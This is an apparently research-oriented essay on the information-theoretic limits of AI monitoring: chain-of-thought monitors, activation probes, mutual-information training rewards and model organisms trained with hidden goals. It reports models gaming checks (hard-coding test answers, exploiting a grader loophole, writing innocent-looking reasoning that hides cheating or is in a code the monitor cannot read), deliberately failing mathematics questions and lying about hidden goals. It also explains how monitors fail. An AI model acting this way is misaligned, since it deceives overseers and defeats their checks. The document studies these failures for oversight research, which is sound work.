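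Both inequalities limit how well a monitor can do. For a yes-or-no property, the remaining uncertainty also puts an upper bound on the ideal monitor's error rate, which can guarantee that a good monitor is possible. An ideal monitor's error rate is never above 50%, and h(e) is at least 2e in that range, so the error rate is at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits. If the reasoning carries 0.9 bits on an even mix, 0.1 bits remain, and the ideal monitor's error rate is between 1.3% and 5%. In the example of rare deception, the same argument gives an error rate of at most 3.5%, which is no help because always guessing "honest" has an error rate of 1%.

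Accuracy is a poor goal when deception is rare. The monitor in the example doesn't improve accuracy, but it cuts the expected loss by 40% if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. In *Generalizing the Fano inequality further*, Bongole, Oechtering and Skoglund (2026) extend Fano's approach to any loss with a fixed maximum. They prove that when data carry little information about the truth, the expected loss is close to what it would be if the two were unrelated. They don't discuss AI monitors, but the theorem covers an overseer who raises the alarm at every flag. If flags were equally common but unrelated to deception, this overseer would lose 0.53 per answer. Because the verdict carries only 0.0081 nats of information, the theorem implies a loss of at least about 0.03. The actual loss is 0.30. The theorem therefore shows that the verdict can't remove almost all of the loss, but it allows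 nearly any smaller improvement.

### When informative reasoning doesn't help

Reasoning can be informative about a response without being informative about the property that matters. Because Y depends only on the prompt and the response, the information that the reasoning carries about the response splits into two parts:

I(R; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(R; Z | X, Y).

The information that the reasoning gives about the response has two parts, one about the property and one about everything else. Suppose a model writes programs that are either honest or cheating and that use either a loop or recursion (a function that calls itself), with all four combinations equally likely. If the reasoning always shows whether the program will use a loop or recursion but never whether it will cheat, I(R; Z | X) is 1 bit and I(Y; Z | X) is zero. No monitor could detect cheating from this reasoning, even though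 it gives half of the information about which kind of program the model will write.

A monitor can therefore gain accuracy from the reasoning only if the reasoning and response share information, but shared information doesn't guarantee a gain. This weakens a popular argument that reasoning is easier to monitor when a model can't complete the task without it. If the model needs the reasoning, the reasoning must affect the response, but that effect may have nothing to do with Y.

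Details that the model settles only when it writes the response are especially hard to predict. In one of Anwar and colleagues' examples, the reasoning correctly describes a recursive algorithm, but whether the program runs out of memory depends on how the code passes a large matrix from one step to the next. By the same argument, an ideal monitor that also reads the response can be at most √(2 · I(Y; R | X, Z)) more accurate than one that reads only the prompt and the reasoning. This limit is large only if several responses could follow the same reasoning and Y differs between them.

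### Why a real monitor falls short

A real monitor can fall short of the ideal in two ways. It may misjudge which response the reasoning will lead to, or it may misjudge whether that response has the property. Anwar and colleagues call the first kind of mistake the information gap and the second the elicitation error. They measure each as an average relative entropy, comparing the true probabilities with the ones the monitor effectively uses. The monitor's accuracy is then below the ideal by at most

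√(2 · (information gap + elicitation error)).

If a model reasons in a private code, a monitor that can't read the code has a large information gap, even if it would recognise cheating immediately in the finished program. Another monitor may understand the reasoning but accept a plausible excuse for cheating, or obey an instruction that the model has planted in the text. These are elicitation errors, which Anwar and colleagues expect to dominate for current models, since these models have limited ability to reason in private codes.

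Distinguishing the information gap from the elicitation error matters because they have different remedies. Training the monitor on examples of the model's reasoning and responses can reduce the gap, while a more capable monitor or a clearer definition of cheating can reduce the error. Using a copy of the model as the monitor eliminates the information gap, since the copy assigns the same probabilities to each response. It does not reduce the elicitation error, which could be large if training has also taught the model to excuse its own misconduct.

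The formula is a weak estimate of how far a monitor falls short. Errors totaling only 0.02 nats already allow a shortfall of 20 percentage points. If the monitor gives zero probability to something that happens, the relative entropy is infinite and the bound places no limit on the shortfall.

### Adding the activations

The same proof covers a monitor that reads the activations A as well as the prompt and the reasoning. Compared with an ideal monitor of the text, its gain in accuracy is

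between 0 and √(2 · I(Y; A | X, Z)).

Within the framework, activations can help a monitor predict a response it hasn't read, but they add nothing about Y once it has read both the prompt and the response. The proof of the bound doesn't assume this, so it also works when Y is a concealed goal and the overseer has the whole transcript T. The bound then becomes √(2 · I(Y; A | T)).

The bound may be of little use when activations are very informative, as in the experiment with two models that deny the same hidden goal, one of them falsely. If the text gives no clue, guessing is right 50% of the time on an even mix of the two models, so activations can improve accuracy by at most 50 percentage points. The probe was right 95.5% of the time, and its verdicts imply that I(Y; A | T) was at least 0.74 bits, or 0.51 nats. At that value, the bound allows a gain of more than 100 percentage points.

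The bound would be more useful to an overseer deciding whether to build a probe. If I(Y; A | T) were at most 0.0005 nats, no probe could raise accuracy by more than 3.2 percentage points. Such a low value is plausible because a model normally computes its activations deterministically from the text.

### Training a model to write informative reasoning

A model's training affects how much its reasoning reveals, so developers could try to increase I(Y; Z | X), but measuring it requires knowing Y. Anwar and colleagues instead reward I(R; Z | X), which requires no labels. They prove that if training raises this quantity by adding to the reasoning without removing anything, at least one property of the response becomes easier for an ideal monitor to predict and none becomes harder, though the added detail might be irrelevant to Y.

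To calculate the reward, they have the model write 16 pieces of reasoning for each prompt, each followed by a response. They then compare the probability of a response r after its own reasoning z with its average probability after all 16:

Î = ln π(r | x, z) − ln [(1/16) Σ_k π(r | x, z_k)],

where π is the probability under the model itself. If a response has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other 15, the average is 0.15 and Î is ln 6, or about 1.8 nats. If the response is equally likely whatever the reasoning, Î is zero. The researchers divide the result by the length of the response, scale it and cap it.

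They tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in settings that made cheating easy. In the coding tasks, the model saw two tests and could earn the full task reward by hard-coding their answers, while a third test stayed hidden. The mathematics problems were difficult, but the grader accepted any negative number as correct, and the instructions hinted at this loophole.

A second copy of the original model served as the monitor. It read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the model was cheating. In some runs, the model earned an additional reward whenever the monitor judged its reasoning innocent, which gave it an incentive to conceal cheating. The researchers then added either the mutual-information reward or an "oracle" reward, which the model earned whenever the monitor's verdict was correct. The oracle reward requires the right answers, so it served as an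 optimistic baseline. These are averages over three runs at the end of training:

| Rewards | Coding: cheating | Coding: monitor accuracy | Mathematics: cheating | Mathematics: monitor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 95.7% | 92.5% | 99.1% | 31.9% |
| Task and innocent verdict | 72.0% | 28.5% | 96.9% | 6.4% |
| Both, plus mutual information | 11.9% | 88.9% | 1.3% | 94.3% |
| Both, plus oracle | 5.5% | 94.4% | 0.7% | 94.4% |

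In the mathematics tasks, the reasoning became misleading even when the model had no incentive to fool the monitor. The model wrote genuine-looking steps and then gave a negative answer anyway. Rewarding innocent verdicts made this worse and produced the same problem in the coding tasks. In one task, the program had to remove nested items from a list. The reasoning described a general method of checking each item, but the code only returned the two expected answers.

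The mutual-information reward nearly eliminated cheating in mathematics and greatly reduced it in coding. Genuine success was lower than with the oracle. 71% of programs passed all three tests, compared with 79% for the oracle, and 19% of mathematics answers were correct, compared with 26% for the oracle. The benefit was smaller in a third setting, where the model translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean and could cheat by writing a trivial statement that the software would accept. In that setting, cheating fell from 98% to 26%, and the monitor's accuracy rose from 1% to 51%.

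The high accuracies are weaker evidence of detection than they look. Once only 1.3% of the mathematics answers are cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is right 98.7% of the time, more often than the actual monitor. Never flagging would be right 88.1% of the time in coding, compared with the monitor's 88.9%, and 74% of the time in the Lean setting, compared with the monitor's 51%. The mutual-information reward clearly changed the model's behaviour, but these figures don't establish that the remaining cheating was easier to detect. Ratings from a separate language model, which scored how completely the reasoning accounted for the response, are better evidence. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating in coding rose from 1.7 with the reward for innocent verdicts to 2.6 when the researchers added the mutual-information reward.

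A model might also get the mutual-information reward without making its reasoning clearer to others. The simplest way is to copy the response into the reasoning, which happened in 53% of the Lean cases. Removing the copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 points in any of the three settings, so copying doesn't explain the results.

Private codes are a more serious concern. The reward uses the model's own probabilities, so reasoning counts as informative if the model can decode it, even if nobody else can. Anwar and colleagues tested this by rewarding a smaller model for solving equations while making the monitor predict that the model would fail. In one of five runs with the mutual-information reward, the model wrote reasoning that the monitor couldn't decode. This run had by far the highest estimate of mutual information, and the monitor nearly always predicted failure.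 The model also became much worse at solving the equations, so many of those predictions were correct and the code was not yet useful. But the run shows that I(R; Z | X) can rise while the reasoning becomes unreadable to the monitor.

### Revealing a strategy or replacing it

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, an October 2026 follow-up by several of the same researchers, explains why less cheating and better detection are so easy to confuse. If a model cheats while its reasoning looks innocent, training can make that reasoning more informative through revelation, where the model still cheats but describes what it is doing, or through replacement, where it switches to ordinary reasoning followed by an honest solution.

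Revelation and replacement can affect mutual information very differently. Suppose that 90% of a model's programs cheat and all its reasoning looks innocent. Labeling the reasoning only as innocent or incriminating then gives no information about cheating. If the model revealed all its cheating, the mutual information would rise to 0.47 bits, but the model would cheat just as often. If it replaced all its cheating with honest solutions, the mutual information would stay at zero because there would be nothing left to predict. The actual reward compares full texts instead of these two labels, so it can increase in either case. Which one happens depends on what the model can already do. Replacement is easy only if the model can already write honest solutions, and revelation is easy only if it sometimes describes its cheating openly.

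Mutual information also does not depend on what the reasoning appears to mean. It would be just as high if innocent-sounding reasoning always led to cheating and incriminating reasoning always led to honest work. The follow-up therefore adds a constraint that penalises changes in which responses follow a given piece of reasoning. This discourages the model from giving its words new private meanings, but it can still change which reasoning it writes.

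The researchers applied this method to a coding model that had already learned to cheat and conceal it, without rewarding either correct solutions or the monitor's verdicts:

| | Before | Mutual information only | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Programs that pass all tests | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor flags | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
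| Other programs that it flags | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

With the constraint, the monitor was right about 80% of the time, roughly seven percentage points more than if it had never flagged anything. Without it, the monitor caught more of the cheating but raised so many false alarms that never flagging would have been more accurate.

To find out how much of the improvement was replacement, the researchers swapped the reasoning between models. The original model solved 12.0% of the tasks when it continued from its own reasoning and 47.6% when it continued from the retrained model's reasoning. The retrained model solved 48.2% from that same reasoning. Nearly all the improvement in correct solutions therefore came from the change in reasoning, since the original model could already turn the new reasoning into correct code. This is strong evidence of replacement. The higher detection rate for the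 remaining cheating is consistent with some revelation.

Revelation was easier to see in a customer-service model that researchers had trained to conceal product defects. Before the new training, the model falsely denied 55.6% of the defects customers asked about, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught 39.5% of those denials. Afterwards, it denied 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1%. The new training might have left only the denials that were easy to catch, so the researchers also looked only at scenarios that produced denials both before and after it. Detection in those scenarios still rose from 38.6% to 92.6%.

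The same training also helped monitors that read activations. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, monitors predicted from partial reasoning whether the response would be safe, and their scores weighted accuracy on safe and unsafe responses equally. The better of two text monitors improved from 63.8% to 74.6%, and a linear probe improved from 71.4% to 80.2%. The probe remained ahead of both text monitors on two similar benchmarks.

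## Do activations reveal anything that the text does not?

Activations often contain no information, in Shannon's sense, that the text lacks. If an overseer can see all the text that a model with known weights has processed, the activations add no information about any property, including deception. They can add information only if something else went into them, such as an instruction the overseer can't see or training the overseer doesn't know about. On HarmBench, a linear probe predicted unsafe responses better than text monitors did, but that result alone doesn't show that the activations contained information missing from the text.

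### The information ceiling

Gao calls this limit an information ceiling. Let T contain everything the model has processed, and let A = f(T), where f is the computation that the model's weights define. Running the model again on the same text gives the same activations, so each transcript t has only one possible value of A. Learning that value can't change the probability of Y:

p(y | t, a) = p(y | t) whenever a = f(t).

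It follows that H(Y | T, A) = H(Y | T), and so

I(Y; A | T) = H(Y | T) − H(Y | T, A) = 0.

Suppose the same transcript occurs 100 times and, for reasons outside the text, its last answer is a lie in 30 of them. An overseer who has read the transcript should put the probability of a lie at 30%. The activations are identical in all 100 cases, so reading them leaves the probability at 30%.

The same limit applies to decisions. An overseer who has the text can apply any rule for acting on activations, h(A), by first running the text through the model, which gives h(f(T)). With unlimited computing power, that overseer can therefore do at least as well as one who has only the activations, whatever the gain function.

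A probe can still beat a text monitor in practice, because the text monitor does not run the model's computation and may miss a pattern that this computation has made easy to read. Gao accepts such gains as evidence that a probe has predictive value, but not that activations contain privileged information or a hidden intent.

### From activations back to the text

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that activations almost never contain less information than the text, although the ceiling allows it. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models, in which the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. If developers draw the starting weights at random from a continuous distribution and then train by gradient descent for a finite number of steps, any two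 different prompts will, with probability one, produce different activations at the last token, which makes the mapping from prompts to activations injective.

The proof has five steps:

1. Take two different prompts and let d(θ) be the squared distance between their final activation vectors when the weights are θ. The operations in a transformer are smooth enough to make d real-analytic, which means that a power series gives its value near every point.
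2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is so thin that a draw from a continuous distribution has no chance of landing in it.
3. The function d is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two prompts. If the prompts differ at an early token, for example, one part of the network can copy that token's value to the last position.
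4. There are finitely many prompts up to any fixed length, so the chance that any pair collides is also zero.
5. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but it can't squash a region with volume into a set of measure zero. Training therefore doesn't create collisions.

Someone could still build a model with collisions, for instance by giving two tokens the same input vector. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. A final vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, while specifying a text of 10,000 tokens can take 170,000 bits if the vocabulary has about 131,000 tokens. Some long texts must therefore share a final vector. However, Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions.

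They also describe an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text from the activations at every position in one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the activations at the first position, then does the same for each later token in turn. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), a slower method recovered 66.9% of ten-token web prompts exactly from the activations of GPT-2, an early language model. A longer search over more candidates raised this to 97.5%. Most errors were common function words, which have many close neighbours among the model's input vectors. The published SIPIT code recovered every prompt in a sample of 100, at about 0.65 seconds per token.

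If the text determines the activations and the activations determine the text, then

I(Y; A) = I(Y; A, T) = I(Y; T).

Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a model's activations from its text. The theorem applies even to an untrained network with random weights, whose activations contain exactly as much information about whether a text includes a lie as those of the most capable model.

### When the ceiling lifts

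Now suppose that the overseer is missing something. Let U be any input to the model's computation that the overseer can't see, and let Θ be the weights, which the overseer may not know either. The activations are a function of T, U and Θ together, so the data-processing inequality gives

I(Y; A | T) ≤ I(Y; U, Θ | T).

Activations can reveal no more about Y than the input and weights the observer is missing would. Gao says only that a claim about activations must state what the observer is missing, but this bound follows from the same reasoning.

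An experiment in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of a missing input. While Qwen3-14B processed a text, the researchers randomly either added a fixed vector to its activations or subtracted it. The text contained no clue about which they had done, but a monitor with access to the model's internal state learned to tell the two apart.

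Missing knowledge of the weights matters more for concealed goals. Suppose that an overseer is talking to one of two models, each equally likely. Training has given model 1 a hidden goal, and model 2 has no such goal. When the overseer asks about the goal, both models deny it in the same words, so the denial is a lie from model 1 and true from model 2. The text is the same either way, so I(Y; T) = 0 and H(Y | T) = 1 bit. If the two networks compute different activations from the text, the activations identify the model and therefore settle whether the denial is a lie:

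I(Y; A | T) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

What the activations can add depends on what the overseer already knows:

| What the overseer knows besides the denial | Remaining uncertainty about the lie | Most that activations can add |
|---|---|---|
| Each model is equally likely | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Model 1 answers one time in 100 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Which model is answering and how developers trained it | 0 | 0 |

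The ceiling also applies, less obviously, to an overseer who has the weights but no record of the training. If the weights count as part of what the overseer sees, the overseer can compute the activations from the text and the weights, so I(Y; A | T, Θ) = 0. Working out from billions of weights whether training has instilled a goal may be extremely hard, and activations may make it much easier, but Shannon information does not measure difficulty.

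The full bit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the two networks only have to compute different numbers to produce it. If developers had trained model 2 on recipes, that alone would distinguish its activations from model 1's and reveal which denial was the lie, even if neither network had any internal sign of lying. The same difference would be useless in a larger population where training on recipes had nothing to do with hidden goals. An experiment with only two models therefore needs further controls to show that a probe has detected a lie.

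### Knowing falsehoods

The experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI resembles the two-model example. Its labels depend on their idea of a knowing falsehood, a statement that the model believes to be false. Such a statement counts even if it turns out to be true, while a misleading statement that the model believes to be true doesn't count.

A falsehood is contextual if the evidence of what the model believes is in the conversation itself, as when a model misreports a search result. It is introspective if that evidence comes from the model's training or from the answers it gives when not under pressure, as when a model denies a goal that is evident only from its training. A perfect reader of the transcript could identify every contextual falsehood, so activations add no information about these in Shannon's sense. Activations can add information about an introspective falsehood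 if the overseer does not know the relevant facts about the model.

The researchers trained the probes almost entirely on contextual falsehoods and false statements about well-known facts, because they could label these without investigating each model's beliefs. The FIBS dataset (Falsehoods in Broad Settings) contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. About three quarters end with a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?" Honest and dishonest first answers are each followed by honest replies in some transcripts and dishonest replies in others, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting a wrong first answer. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are incorrect.

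The researchers trained three types of probe besides the small transformer, which they call the axial probe. Two of them, a linear probe and a small neural network, each read a single token. The third (EFC) is based on averages and covariances and, like the axial probe, reads the whole last exchange. On held-out FIBS transcripts from one large model, the single-token probes had AUROCs of 0.925 and 0.956, while the EFC and axial probes reached 0.997 and 0.998. In most tests, the researchers also added a question about the model's conduct and measured how much the probe's score changed when they filled in "Yes" or "No".

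### Comparing probes with text monitors

In SHADE-Arena, the difference between probes and text monitors was larger at a strict threshold than one would expect from the AUROCs. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and a 1% false positive rate, the EFC probe flagged 73% of the steps from the start of the secret side task onward. Qwen3.5-397B itself flagged 30% when it read a transcript of its own actions. But with Kimi K3 as the agent, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 65.1% of these steps as a text monitor, slightly more than the best probe's 64.5%. The researchers set each threshold on the test steps themselves, so these rates may not hold in deployment.

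This comparison doesn't show that activations reveal more than the full text, because the text monitors were given only part of it. The agent's side task was stated outright in its system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. The text monitors were given the user's request and the agent's actions, but not the system prompt or the agent's reasoning. The activations depended on the system prompt, so they gave the probes indirect information about it.

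A probe might have detected the secret instruction instead of the misconduct. The design partly controls for this, because steps an agent took before starting its side task counted as innocent, and a probe that reacted only to the instruction would have raised false alarms on them. But other innocent steps came from agents with no secret instruction, so detecting the instruction could still have improved the score.

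### A lie that the transcript doesn't show

Activations could add the most in detecting introspective falsehoods, but earlier detectors did badly on them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a comparison of seven kinds of lie in which every detector did worst on lies that couldn't be identified from the transcript alone.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on eight model organisms, all versions of Qwen3.6-27B trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. UK AISI built seven of them, including one that invents citations and one that deliberately fails mathematics questions in English but not in Spanish. The FAR.AI researchers built the eighth, which steers business customers toward a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs. They removed the written reasoning before running the probes because the goal often appeared in it.

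The axial probe had an AUROC of 0.995 in the comparison of two models that deny the same goal. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest answers, so it would flag 48.5% of the denials in an even mix of the two. Knowing whether a denial is a lie would then reduce the uncertainty about the probe's verdict from 0.999 bits to an average of 0.261 bits, which gives the figure of 0.74 bits for its verdicts.

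This result comes from the organism that was easiest to catch. The researchers also compared each organism's lies about its own goal with its honest denials of other goals. At a false positive rate of at most 2%, the axial probe caught 94% of the lies about Bird Labs, but the median across the eight organisms was 40% and the lowest was 5%. With an even mix of lies and honest answers, a probe that flags 40% of lies and 2% of honest answers provides only about 0.19 bits of information about whether an answer is a lie.

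The models' output probabilities were just as informative. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This score had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe, and detected a median of 39% of the lies at the same false positive limit. These probabilities don't appear in a transcript, but someone who can question the model repeatedly could estimate them from how often it gives each answer, though rare admissions would take many attempts to observe. The transcript of a single denial may therefore contain no evidence of a lie even though further questioning could produce some.

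### What else could the probe be reading?

The probe may be responding to traces that training has left throughout the network. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports such traces in 33 model organisms. The researchers compared each model's activations before and after finetuning, using only the first five tokens of unrelated web text. The average difference often revealed the subject of the finetuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the effect.

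Traces like these could distinguish two organisms even if neither had an internal sign of lying. They are less likely to explain the results within a single organism, because a trace that is present in every conversation can't separate that organism's lies from its own honest denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a separate probe for each organism, using its activations on true and false statements from FIBS.

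The probe could still be separating lies from honest denials by the subject of the question, because the lies always concern the organism's own goal and the honest denials concern other goals. The Bird Labs organism allows a test of this because it pursues its goal only when the system prompt says that the customer is on the enterprise tier. On the free tier, it behaves like the original model, so the same denial is true. The probe flagged 94% of the denials about Bird Labs on the enterprise tier, but only 2% on the free tier. It flagged at most 2% of the denials about other goals on the enterprise tier. The probe therefore responds to the combination of subject and tier that makes the denial a lie, not to either one alone.

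But something other than lying also affects the scores. On the free tier, the probe still tended to score denials about Bird Labs higher than denials about other goals, with an AUROC of 0.745. This could reflect the subject of the question or a remnant of the inactive goal. The effect was too small to set off many alarms at the chosen threshold, but it would cause false positives at a lower one.

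The tier test also doesn't show whether the probe detects a false statement or an active goal, because the organism lies about Bird Labs exactly when the goal is active. The researchers trained this organism to admit its goal to anyone who gives a password, and used the password to check that the training had worked. Giving the password on the enterprise tier could distinguish the two explanations, because the goal would be active but the admission would be true. The admission should then trigger a probe for active goals but not a probe for falsehoods.

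Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a denial as a lie only if the model's written reasoning, which the probe never saw, showed the hidden goal. This makes the labels more reliable, but it excludes models that pursue a goal without mentioning it in their reasoning, so the results may not carry over to them.

The organism that fails mathematics questions shows a difficulty with the definition of belief. The probe's AUROC was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the researchers first gave the organism a mathematics question and left its answer in the conversation. They conclude that the model may not have believed it had the goal until it saw an example of its own behaviour. A separate monitor, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst on this organism, which gives the explanation some support. But the example also put a deliberately wrong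 answer into the transcript, so the later denial contradicted visible evidence, as in the contextual falsehoods on which the probe had trained. If a probe's failure can count as evidence that the model lacks the belief, the test is also less able to show that the probe is wrong.

### Does the original computation matter?

Oldfield and colleagues ask how much a monitor gains from access to the computation that produced an answer. In their main experiment, a model reads an online post and judges whether its author behaved badly. The prompt hints at one of the two verdicts, and the model answers with a single token and no written reasoning. The monitor considers only cases where the model gave the hinted verdict, and has to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

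The monitor is a small trainable addition to the model. It switches on after the conversation ends, when it can use the model's internal state from the whole conversation. The researchers trained one monitor on the original computation and others on altered versions, always with labels from the original run. One version kept the conversation word for word but added a system prompt. Another packed the same words into a single user message, and a third paraphrased the post. The researchers also tested a simple score based on how strongly the model preferred the verdict in the hint. These are the average AUROCs over five runs:

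| What the monitor used | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original computation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same words, added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same words in a single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased post | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Strength of the model's preference | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The original computation outperformed the best altered version by 0.004 to 0.014. For Gemma-4-12B, the 95% confidence interval for this difference included zero. The advantage was just as small in a second task, where the monitor had to detect whether an instruction planted in a tool's output had made an agent accept a piece of code.

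These differences can't reflect extra Shannon information. The weights were fixed and the model always chose its most likely answer, so an ideal observer with the text could delete the hint, run the model again and find the correct label. The two versions that kept the original words contained everything this observer would need. The original computation only made the label slightly easier to predict. The paraphrase lost the exact wording, which can affect the model's answer. Its AUROC was 0.07 to 0.10 below the original's.

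Exact wording matters most in cases where paraphrasing the post would change whether the hint altered the verdict. Every method did worse on these cases, and the score based on the model's preference fell by as much as 0.275. The monitor trained on the original computation still had the highest average for all four models, often by a larger margin than before. The overall average therefore obscures that the original computation is considerably more useful in these cases.

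The experiment compares one computation by the model with another, so the figure of 0.014 does not measure the advantage of activations over text. Every trained monitor, including those that used altered versions, ran inside the model it was monitoring and benefited from that model's processing of the text.

On this view, the small advantage is compatible with the FAR.AI probe's success. Oldfield and colleagues changed the computation but kept the weights the same, and the weights were enough to recover most of what the monitor needed. In the comparison of two denials, the weights differed and determined which denial was a lie. The FAR.AI researchers also changed the computation. They removed the reasoning that preceded each denial, added a follow-up question, supplied the answer, and ran the altered conversation through the model. The probe could still detect the hidden goal because training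 had stored it in the weights.

An overseer who has the weights and a complete record of the input may therefore have little need to save activations while the model runs. Oldfield and colleagues found that monitors trained on a replayed conversation performed almost identically to monitors trained on the live one. Live activations become essential when the record omits something that influenced them, such as a deleted system prompt or a vector that someone added during the run. An outside auditor who has the transcript but not the weights can't replay anything, so activations could give that auditor information that no analysis of the transcript would.

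## How much of the information can a monitor of limited power use?

Mutual information doesn't account for the computing power needed to extract information, so an auditor who has the transcript and the model's weights counts as already having everything the activations could add. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure that accounts for computing power by specifying which predictors the observer can use.

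### Information for a particular class of readers

The definition starts from a class of predictors, V, such as all linear probes on one layer. Each predictor takes an observation and assigns a probability to every possible value of Y. The class must also let the observer ignore the observation, which a linear probe can do by setting all its weights to zero and keeping only a constant. The rest takes three steps:

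1. Find the lowest average penalty that a predictor in V can achieve without the observation, using the same logarithmic penalty as du Pin Calmon and Fawaz. This is H_V(Y). If the class can state any base rate, it equals the ordinary entropy H(Y).
2. Find the lowest average penalty that a predictor in V can achieve with the activations: H_V(Y | A) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[A](Y)], where f[A](Y) is the probability that f assigns to the true value.
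3. Subtract the second from the first: I_V(A → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | A).

The result is the usable information. If V contains every possible predictor, it equals the mutual information.

Suppose that two numbers in an activation vector are each 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability, and that an answer is a lie exactly when the two numbers differ. The mutual information between the two numbers and whether the answer is a lie is 1 bit. A linear probe bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the numbers, and no choice of weights does better than assigning every answer a 50% probability of being a lie. The usable information for linear probes is therefore zero. A neural network with two hidden units can compute whether the numbers differ, so the usable information for such networks is 1 bit.

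Encryption is a more extreme case. Suppose that half the transcripts in a set contain an obvious lie, and someone encrypts them all with RSA, whose encryption key is public. The public key and the encrypted text together determine the original text, so an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt everything. Each encrypted transcript therefore still carries 1 bit about whether it contains a lie. But if the encryption is secure, the usable information for any practical text classifier is almost zero.

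### What changes when the reader is limited

Decrypting the transcripts raises the usable information from almost nothing to nearly 1 bit. Mutual information could not increase this way, because of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing creates no new information about Y and only makes the existing information easier to use. A language model's layers can likewise turn a pattern that is hard to find in the text into one that a probe can detect with a weighted sum.

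Unlike mutual information, usable information also depends on which variable is observed and which is predicted. For example, modern cryptography relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An observer limited to efficient programs can compute the output of such a function from its input, but may learn almost nothing about the input from the output.

This asymmetry breaks the chain rule, which says that the entropy of a pair is the entropy of one member plus the entropy that remains in the other once the first is known, in either order. Let X be a random 128-bit number and W the output of a one-way function that gives every X a different 128-bit output. X has 128 bits of entropy, and W adds none because it can be computed from X. In the other order, W has 128 bits, and X adds another 128 if a limited observer who knows W can still only guess at X. Finzi,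 Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the chain rule fails in general for observers with limited time.

A short observation can remove far more uncertainty than its own length. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from random bits. If it expands 128 bits into a million, the string's Shannon entropy is only 128 bits, but Finzi and colleagues prove that for a time-limited observer, the entropy is close to the string's full length. Telling that observer the seed therefore removes about a million bits of uncertainty. *A Convex Analysis Approach to Computational Entropy* (2013) reports that the "leakage chain rule", which cryptographers would like to use to rule out such jumps, is false in general for conditional computational entropy, a measure of the uncertainty facing an efficient attacker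 who already has some data. An overseer therefore can't use the number of bits in an extra piece of evidence to limit how much it might help a monitor.

### Why activations are worth measuring again

The information ceiling and the injectivity theorem make mutual information useless for comparing a model's activations with its text. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a system that assigns a different whole number to every sentence. These numbers and the activations of BERT, an early language model, have exactly the same mutual information with any property of the sentences. But BERT's activations have more usable information about whether a sentence is positive or negative, because a simple probe can often detect this from them but not from an arbitrary number.

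For an overseer who already has the transcript, the relevant quantity is

I_V(A → Y | T) = H_V(Y | T) − H_V(Y | T, A).

The extra information that a limited monitor can use from the activations A, beyond what it can use from the transcript T, can be positive even when I(Y; A | T) is zero. To estimate a quantity like this, Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on a baseline representation together with a block of zeros, and another on the baseline together with the activations. The estimate is how much better the second probe performs than the first. For monitoring, the baseline would be features of the transcript.

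Measuring a text monitor and a probe separately can understate how much the probe adds. Suppose that half of all answers are lies, that the text monitor catches 80% of them, that the probe catches only the other 20%, and that neither raises false alarms. The text monitor's verdicts carry 0.61 bits about whether an answer is a lie and the probe's carry 0.11, so the probe looks redundant. But together they catch every lie and carry the full 1 bit, so the probe adds 0.39 bits to the text monitor's verdict.

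Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in ELMo, an older language model. When they subtracted the score of a probe given only individual words from the score of a probe given a layer's activations, the information about parts of speech appeared to fall from 0.20 bits in one layer to 0.16 in the next. When they also gave the words to the second probe, the information fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. About half of the apparent loss was information that the words already supplied.

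### What a probe's log loss measures

Training a probe to minimize the logarithmic penalty is a search for the best predictor in the probe's class. The trained probe's average penalty on new answers, called the held-out log loss, therefore estimates H_V(Y | A) for that class. If training does not find the best predictor, the estimate of usable information will tend to be too low.

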